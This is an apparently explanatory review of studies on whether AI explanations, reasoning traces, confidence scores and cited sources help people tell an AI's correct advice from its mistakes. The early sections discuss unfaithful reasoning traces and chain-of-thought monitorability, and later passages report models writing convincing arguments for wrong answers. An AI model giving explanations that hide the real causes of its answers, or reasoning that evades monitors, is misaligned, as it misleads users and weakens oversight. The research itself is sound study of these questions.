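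After training on examples, models became substantially better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including in settings the training hadn't covered. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words had weaker and mixed results. With reasoning models, many causes remained hard to predict even from the visible trace. These results and Mayne and colleagues' findings suggest that self-explanations are useful when a decision depends on a few obvious factors and much less useful when the cause is unexpected.

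### When the model has to write

Much of the evidence against treating reasoning traces as explanations comes from hint tests on multiple-choice questions, where a hint can change the answer without any written reasoning. Longer problems are different because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later.

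Suppose a model adds up 40 purchases and keeps a running total in its reasoning trace. It writes 412 where the total should be 421, and its final answer is 9 too low. The trace contains the number the model went on to use, so a reader can find the mistake and correct it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) and others finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

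Even then, the trace may be more like rough working than an explanation. The same paper cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues (2025) to treat the trace as part of the computation's state, stored outside the network, rather than as a message to a reader. Rough working can contain all the important numbers and still leave out why the model chose one method over another. Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that traces can lead to correct answers without being meaningful to a reader.

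An incomplete trace can still help with monitoring. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues (2025) that monitoring requires only that traces correlate with dangerous behaviour, not that they record the computation exactly. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it can change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it was reduced in GPT-6 Astra.

Users can benefit in the same way when they can check the steps. Anyone with a calculator can verify a running total without knowing whether the trace is complete. But if a trace gives reasons for diagnosing avascular necrosis and omits that the patient had suggested it, a doctor could find every sentence medically sound and still not know that the model might have justified a different diagnosis if the patient had suggested that one.

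## What did studies of AI advice find before explanations came from language models?

Long before chatbots wrote out reasons for their answers, researchers were testing whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. Most of these experiments used a classifier, a model that picks one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. The classifier recommended a label, some participants also saw an explanation, and each participant made the final decision. The researchers knew the right labels, so they could count how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice.

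These explanations rarely cover much of the computation. They might highlight the words that most affected the output, show similar past cases, or describe what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

### When the AI is simply better

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In these studies, people usually did better with the AI and its explanations than on their own, but the AI alone did even better.

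| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

On the hotel reviews, someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 87.0%. When advice is right that often, anything that makes people follow it more raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

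*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, though they usually did better than people working alone. The combination tended to beat both partners when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Whether the advice came with an explanation made no significant difference.

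### Confidence scores and coloured bars

The income study in the table, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), was an attempt to narrow the gap between people and AI. The researchers asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, based on eight attributes such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw some information from the AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's.

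Half the workers saw a confidence score, which showed how often the AI was right on similar cases, for example 9 times out of 10. They chose the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers who didn't see the score relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The scores so improved trust calibration, even for workers who had to hand over the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction.

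Final accuracy did not improve, however. Workers were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so relying on their own judgment when its confidence score was low did not help. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already.

In a second experiment, nine workers saw an explanation instead of a confidence score. It was a chart with one bar per attribute, whose length showed how far that attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The bars come from the Shapley method, which divides a prediction into contributions that add up:

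$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here b is the starting value for an average person and each φ is the contribution of one attribute. A positive score means the AI predicts an income above $50,000, and a score near zero means the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose b is −4 and being married adds 5 to the scores of two people. If the other attributes add a total of 5 for one person and nothing for the other, their scores are 6 and 1. The AI is much less sure about the second person, but a worker would have to add up the bars to notice this. A worker who looks only at the longest bar sees the same sensible reason, marriage, in both charts.

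The workers who saw these charts relied on the AI about as often as those who saw nothing extra, regardless of the AI's confidence, and they were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people just checked whether the main reasons made sense. But the group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Beer, books and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 recruits and about 100 people in each group. They chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, so that each would have a chance to correct the other. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

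One group worked without the AI, and another saw its recommendation and confidence. The remaining groups also got explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported either the recommended label alone or both labels. For the LSAT, one of the researchers used a preparation book to write short arguments for the answers. In an adaptive version, participants saw the explanation for the AI's second-ranked answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

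On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the recommended label scored 88%. In all three tasks, every group with AI help beat both people alone and the AI alone. But no kind of explanation, including those written by a person, significantly improved scores over showing the AI's confidence alone.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages hide these opposing effects. With only two labels, discrimination is people's accuracy when the AI is right plus their accuracy when it is wrong, minus 100%. Overall accuracy weights the two figures by how often each case occurs, so it may not show a fall in discrimination. The figures below are invented, except for the AI's accuracy of 84%.

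| | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | Overall accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 95% | 60% | 89.4% | 55 points |
| With explanation | 96% | 55% | 89.4% | 51 points |

The confidence score was also hard to beat because it predicted the AI's mistakes so well. When Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of the eight mistakes fell in the less confident half. For the beer reviews, someone who accepted all 25 confident recommendations and judged the other 25 reviews alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would score 89%. The confidence group also scored 89%, although few participants reported using such a cut-off.

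Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its recommended label did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to be wary because they saw the right answer after every review.

### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a better interface might make them stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing, which required them to make their own choice first, wait before seeing the suggestion, or ask to see it.

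Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might reject the most effective ones. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most from the designs.

People could still overrely less on AI advice because they distrust all of it, rather than because they are better at telling good advice from bad. But the cognitive forcing results show that when and how people receive advice can matter as much as what the explanation contains.

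### Similar cases, correctable concepts and ranges

Later studies tried explanations that give people more information. Valerie Chen, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues (2023) compared highlighted features with similar past cases as explanations, on tasks that included the census data Zhang and colleagues had used. The highlights increased overreliance and didn't improve decisions. People who saw similar cases made better decisions than those who saw highlights, and did better than either the AI or people working alone. One possible reason is that a similar case with a known outcome can contradict the AI's prediction, while highlighted features only show what the prediction relied on.

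In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied models that first predict concepts people can recognise, then use only those concepts to choose an answer. For a skin image, the concepts include clinical terms like "plaque" and "scale". Participants could correct a concept with a slider and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten images, and 104 lay people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves.

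The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they made a correction and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues think corrections helped calibrate trust, because the first rate is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. But experts probably made corrections where they already had doubts. An agreement rate close to the model's accuracy also doesn't show that they agreed with the right diagnoses. Experts who made corrections were hardly more accurate (78.6%) than those who made none (78.0%).

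Corrections seemed to have the opposite effect among lay people, who agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves with a correction and 77.1% of the rest. However, this measure includes agreement with either the model's original suggestion or its suggestion after the correction, so people who used the sliders had more chances to agree. Agreement with the original suggestion was almost identical, at 76.7% with a correction and 77.1% without.

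Seeing the concepts significantly improved lay people's accuracy, but corrections didn't. Compared with no explanation, concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. In blackjack, the concepts include the total of the player's cards, which anyone can check by looking at the cards. The evidence is weak because the result was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042).

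Counterfactual explanations show what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds in a study of house prices. A point counterfactual gives a single value, for example that the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the house were 12 square metres smaller. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 10 to 14 square metres. Each of the 236 participants saw one of the two kinds of counterfactual, a list of important features, or no explanation.

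People who saw intervals estimated prices more accurately than the group without explanations while the AI's prediction and the explanation were on screen, but they were no better at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house. In the last part of the experiment, participants chose whether to set the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all ten features of the house. When three features were hidden, every group let the AI set most prices, and the rates were similar. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect on reliance.

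The extra reliance may well have helped, because participants tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. But Röber and colleagues didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so we can't tell whether intervals helped people choose when to rely on the AI or just made them rely on it more.

### Do people treat explanations as signs of competence?

One possible reason for these results is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. They would then accept more of its advice, right or wrong, as they did on beer reviews and LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which even wrong explanations made listeners agree.

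This can only be a partial account, because explanations often don't make people more trusting. In Zhang and colleagues' small group, the bars had no detectable effect on reliance, and neither did point counterfactuals or feature lists in the house price study. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people felt slightly more confident in their decisions with AI predictions than without them, but explanations did not increase their confidence further.

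People may reject too much advice even when it comes with an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 49.8% after seeing its answers and 48.8% after also seeing explanations. If the AI's record held, they would have scored about 76% by accepting every answer. The surer they were of their own first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. If explanations worked mainly as signs of the AI's competence, they should have raised both acceptance and accuracy here.

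### Do explanations make answers cheaper to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI claims that exit B of a maze is the right one, checking the claim could mean solving the whole maze. If the AI also highlights a route to exit B, anyone can check whether the route runs through a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't make the AI's answer as easy to verify, because a negative review may contain several positive phrases, so the reader still has to read all of it to judge the overall opinion.

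The account fits several of the results. LSAT explanations were arguments that took effort to evaluate, and only 2% of the participants who mentioned using them said they had used them to validate the AI's reasoning, compared with 17% for reviews. Senoner and colleagues found a large benefit for factory inspectors looking for faults on circuit boards. According to a summary of the results reproduced in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), heatmaps marking the suspicious area raised accuracy, averaged over good and faulty boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. An inspector who knows where to look can quickly see whether a part is missing.

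But people can also calibrate their trust without verifying anything. Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores didn't make any prediction easier to check, yet people used them to decide when to rely on the AI. So "only" is too strong if the aim is calibrated trust. The account better explains why highlights and arguments so rarely help people catch particular mistakes.

### Is checking worth the effort?

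Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain, so even an easy check may not be worth making. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes like the one above. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone. Overreliance also depended on how difficult the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

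In a simplified version of the idea, a person who would otherwise accept the AI's answer checks it if

$$q\, r\, V > c$$

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, r is the chance that checking leads to the right answer, V is the value of being right and c is the cost of checking. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each review judged correctly, and the AI was wrong 16% of the time. Even a perfect check was therefore worth only 0.8 cents on average, before the bonuses for high overall scores, and a review took about 17 seconds. Accepting the AI's label was a reasonable choice for anyone in a hurry.

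On this view, explanations can help by reducing c or raising r. Cognitive forcing works differently, because people who have already made their own choice have done most of the checking. This would also explain why people who enjoy thinking benefit most and why the designs are unpopular. In Furby and colleagues' study, only 23 of the 52 lay people who had sliders used them, which also fits this account.

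But willingness to check is not enough if r is low. The workers in the income study earned money for correct predictions and had ten seconds to think before they could submit each one, but they knew less than the AI. The account also doesn't predict the direction of every result. It implies that an explanation people can't easily check should leave overreliance unchanged, yet on the LSAT such explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong answers. This may be partly because people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, so the accounts probably complement each other.

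### Feeling that one understands

Truss and colleagues measured trust but did not test whether people could recognise mistakes. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained the predictions or general behaviour of machine learning models, on subjects such as credit risk and bike rentals. Participants rated each chart once on its own and once with a plain-English description written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

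On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the model's prediction by 0.26. The researchers then estimated how much of the gain in trust went through perceived understanding:

$$\text{total effect} = a\,b + c'$$

Here a is the effect of the text on perceived understanding (0.351), b is how much trust rose with each extra point of perceived understanding (0.682), and c′ is the rest of the text's effect on trust (0.016). The product of a and b is 0.239, nearly all of the total effect of 0.255. Trust increased in the same people whose sense of understanding increased.

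This doesn't prove that understanding caused the trust. Participants gave both ratings at the same time, so a well-written text might have made them more favourable in general. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding, since the study didn't test comprehension. The study also didn't measure reliance or compare trust in correct predictions with trust in wrong ones.

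In at least one case, the text also gave people a direct reason to trust the system. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and its description of the circuit board heatmap ended with the inspectors' improved results. Of the seven charts, this one had the largest gain in perceived understanding, although it was also among the hardest to understand without the text. The accuracy figures are evidence that heatmaps help inspectors in general, but they don't show whether the AI was right about the board in the picture.

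## Do explanations help people tell a language model's correct answers from its wrong ones?

People are probably slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a language model explains its answers, but most experiments are too small for us to be sure. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations can also make people accept more of its mistakes. Links and passages that people can check seem to help more than arguments.

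### Eight exam problems

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned high school graduates to five groups of 25. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems, because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

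One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups read text that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One read an argument that the answer was correct, which V3 was instructed to write even when the answer was wrong. The other read arguments for and against the answer.

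| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement, while traces and one-sided arguments merely persuade them. The last column, which they don't report, fits poorly with that conclusion. People who saw a full trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. They told correct answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. Even the one-sided argument raised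 acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8.

They also say that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When half of the answers are correct, this is

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{w}{r + w}$$

where r is the acceptance rate for correct answers and w is the rate for wrong ones. But false trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. It was 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 41.9% with the full trace.

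The two-sided arguments were the only addition that substantially lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%. However, people who saw them also accepted fewer correct answers than people who saw a full trace, so they were more cautious but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Could the differences be chance?

Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If we treat these as independent, which is only roughly true because each person made eight, the standard error of a discrimination score is

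$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

For the full trace, this gives 6.6 points, or a margin of error of about 13 points. The trace's advantage over the bare answer is 14.8 points, but the true difference could plausibly be from −4 to 34. The advantage of the two-sided arguments is just as uncertain. Pooling all four kinds of explanation gives a gain of about 12 points, with a range from −4 to 27.

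The significance tests in the paper's appendix only compare other conditions with two-sided arguments, so none tests whether a trace is better than no explanation. People judged significantly more answers correctly with two-sided arguments than with no explanation (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly more wrong answers with one-sided than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017). Full traces did not differ significantly from two-sided arguments in overall accuracy or in either acceptance rate.

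Even the two significant results are uncertain. In the appendix's comparison of raw percentages, the ranges for both differences include zero. The statistical model behind the p-values gives narrower ranges than samples of this size normally allow, so those p-values are weaker evidence than usual.

### When a trace seems unhelpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full traces, even though R1 wrote the traces before it answered and V3 wrote the arguments afterwards. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people who saw each answer alone rated those with unfaithful explanations as highly as those with faithful ones. Readers are evidently poor at judging whether an explanation shows how the model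 reached its answer.

The percentages reported for the full traces imply the following counts.

| Trace rated | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 4 points |
| Unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 30 points |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They were much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. A confusing trace may be a weak sign that the model's reasoning went wrong, and a tidy summary could remove that sign. But people rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

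Explanations seemed to help most when people didn't already know the answer. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged correctly 47.4% of the time with the answer alone, 61.7% with a full trace and 64.0% with two-sided arguments. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone, but only 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. Some of them may have changed their minds after reading the counter-arguments. But few people can have known the answers to problems this hard, so this drop may well be due to chance.

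### Arguments for the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 people. They chose 12 factual questions, each with two possible answers, that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from an invented model called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

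| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When answers came without any additions, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. Kim and colleagues correctly report that explanations increased reliance on both kinds of answer, but the increase was 11.0 points for correct answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, so discrimination improved by 6.4 points. By the same rough calculation as before, the true change could be between −3 and 16 points. One-sided arguments produced a similar pattern in Palod and colleagues' study, which makes a small benefit more believable,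 but neither study alone establishes it.

One reason for such a benefit could be that a false claim is harder to argue for. ChatGPT wrote all the explanations after Kim and colleagues told it which answer to defend. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of the 12 for correct answers. One of the three stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

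The contradictions helped, but most people still accepted the answer, even though checking the Brazil example takes only a rough division. There were only three such questions, so something else about them could explain the lower acceptance. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in 2024, and a newer model's explanations may contain fewer contradictions for readers to notice.

Language models also give explanations for wrong answers even when no one has told them which side to take. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be as misleading as possible. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table gives people's accuracy in three of the study's five groups, split by whether ChatGPT was right.

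| Help given | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

With ChatGPT's help, people did worse than chance on the claims it got wrong. Some said its explanation looked convincing because it quoted the retrieved passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. But no group saw the verdict without the explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation.

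### Longer answers and friendly questions

Some features of a response make people more confident in the answer even though they are unrelated to its accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. In an experiment with three explanation lengths, longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

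Questions from the model can have a similar effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in the instructions. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change in behaviour.

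### Arguments on both sides

If a one-sided argument makes people accept too much, also showing them the case against the answer might help. Si and colleagues tested this with another group, not shown in the table, that read one ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This group overrelied less on wrong explanations, but it was no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

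Opposing arguments can help only if the reader can tell which is better. When arguing against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as evidence of other visits. It also said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Most readers could see that this argument fails, which should make them more confident that the claim is true.

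On harder problems, the case against a correct answer may just sound like general caution. R1 correctly solved an integral from Palod and colleagues' problems. V3's case against the answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify any in the solution. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether those warnings apply. This may be why the two-sided arguments made people more cautious about all answers than the full traces did.

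### Evidence that people can check

Sources have the best experimental support. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, source links without an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. This widened the gap between the two by 16.2 points, with a plausible range of about 6 to 26. Explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers even when people had links, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

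The links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened at least one link, they accepted 81.7% of the correct answers but still accepted 63.0% of the wrong ones. When they opened none, they accepted 74.8% of the correct answers and 75.8% of the wrong ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. This comparison overstates the benefit of reading sources if careful people are more likely to click.

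Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links that mostly contained accurate information, but commercial systems often cite pages that don't support their statements. Irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look better. Some participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking links.

Si and colleagues gave one group of people Wikipedia passages to help them judge claims, and showed another group ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. The group with passages didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, but agreed with it on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 22 points for the group that saw the verdict and explanation. The passages therefore seemed to be better at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, but with 16 people in each group, the 11-point difference could easily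 be chance. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation), because ChatGPT was usually right and the explanation helped more than the passages on those claims. People also took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation.

Giving people both the passages and the explanation worked no better than giving them the passages alone. People may read the explanation first and use the passages to confirm it, or they may learn nothing from the explanation that isn't already in the passages.

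Many people don't check evidence even when it is one click away. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues planted two kinds of mistake in an assistant's recommendations. Only one of 21 people noticed a factual error that contradicted the source behind a clickable badge, while six noticed a recommendation that broke one of the requirements they could see. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main study because so few people found them.

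One response is to do more of the checking for the reader. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same question, one based on relevant passages and one worse, and asked which they trusted more. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 when they saw the pair again with explanations. Notes that linked each statement to its source, or warned that it had none, produced the most switches from the worse answer to the better one.

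That is a large improvement, but the notes made it almost obvious which answer to choose. For example, one described the answer as having "no traceable origin". Such notes would help only if a system could produce them reliably. In this study, the researchers already knew which answers were worse because they had made them worse. The study was also small, and six of its 21 participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants only compared answers and never had to decide whether to accept one on its own.

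In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It checks every claim in the answer against those in the papers, marks the ones that have no support, and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text written by a language model, and did a similar task with ordinary citations.

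The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't rely on its text any less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure, a cluttered interface and the effort of rewriting. They measured reliance by edit distance, the number of characters someone changed in the model's text. However, correcting the only false number in a paragraph may change just two characters, while rewriting a correct paragraph for style may change hundreds. The result shows that people didn't edit more, but not whether they kept the false claims or whether the drop in trust was deserved.

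### Telling people how sure the model is

A model could also state its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer from the scores it gave to the four letters:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Here s is the logarithm of the probability the model gave each letter, and p is that probability rescaled so that the four values add up to one. Users don't normally see p. In an illustration from the paper, a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, while someone who reads the explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be correct.

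The researchers had the models write explanations that opened with wording expressing low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Readers can use matched wording to identify which answers need more care, which they can't do with a disclaimer attached to every answer. But the wording can't be more informative than the model's own confidence, and Yona and colleagues found that such signals separate correct from incorrect factual answers only moderately well. The explanation study also measured what people believed about the answers, which may differ from what they would do with them.

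Other warnings have mostly made people more cautious without improving their judgement. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer logic questions and estimate quantities in images. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that left readers to work out the final answer. These designs reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to follow correct advice. In some cases, people became more confident after making the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model.

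Highlighting uncertain words may fail because a model's uncertainty about wording can be high when its uncertainty about the fact is low, or the reverse. Readers also have to work out what several highlighted words mean for the whole answer. Matched wording avoids that step, which may be why it did better. However, the two studies used different tasks, and no experiment here compared the methods directly.

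### What if the model is usually right?

Palod, Kim and their colleagues made half of the answers wrong. This makes discrimination easier to measure, but people usually work with models that are right more often. If a model's accuracy is A, the share of its answers that people judge correctly is

$$\text{accuracy} = A\,r + (1-A)(1-w)$$

Applying this to Kim and colleagues' acceptance rates changes which design looks best.

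| Shown with the answer | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When half of the answers are wrong, people are most accurate with links alone. When 90% are correct, people are more accurate with explanations than with links alone, even though they are worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. As with the fake hotel reviews, following the AI more often is enough to raise accuracy here.

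The calculation assumes that people would accept a better model's answers at the same rates, on equally hard questions. They would probably learn to trust the better model more, so the real figures should be higher. But a company could easily choose explanations over links without noticing that its users had become worse at spotting mistakes, if it tested these designs with a highly accurate model and measured only how often users reached the right answer.

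## Do explanations drawn from inside the model help the people who use them?

There is no good evidence yet that explanations drawn from inside the model help the people who use them, mostly because researchers have hardly tested this. The experiments on chatbot answers tested arguments, reasoning traces and sources, but not displays of the model's activations. A few small studies have shown users such displays, but they mainly measured trust. Studies of auditors, who examine a model for hidden problems, measured whether the auditor found the problem. In most of the recent ones, the auditor was a language model.

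### Eighty people and a chart of traits

Karny and colleagues tested their persona vectors, which turn the activations for a system prompt into trait scores, with 80 people recruited online. Each person wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot, then had ten minutes to chat with it and could revise the prompt. Of the 80, 42 saw a round chart of how strongly the chatbot was likely to express traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions.

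After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 in the other group. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but this was one of ten comparisons between the groups. The table gives the p-value for each.

| Question | Before the chart | After the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the chatbot? | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.437 |
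| Could you predict its unintended behaviour? | 0.395 | 0.525 | 0.159 |
| Could you predict its negative unintended behaviour? | 0.771 | 0.440 | 0.543 |
| Did you get the character you wanted? | – | 0.315 | – |

Even if the chart had no effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, though this figure is rough because the tests overlap. The first row is a bigger problem for the conclusion, because the group that was about to see the chart already trusted the chatbot somewhat more than the other group did. That difference was not significant, but it went in the same direction as the later one, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

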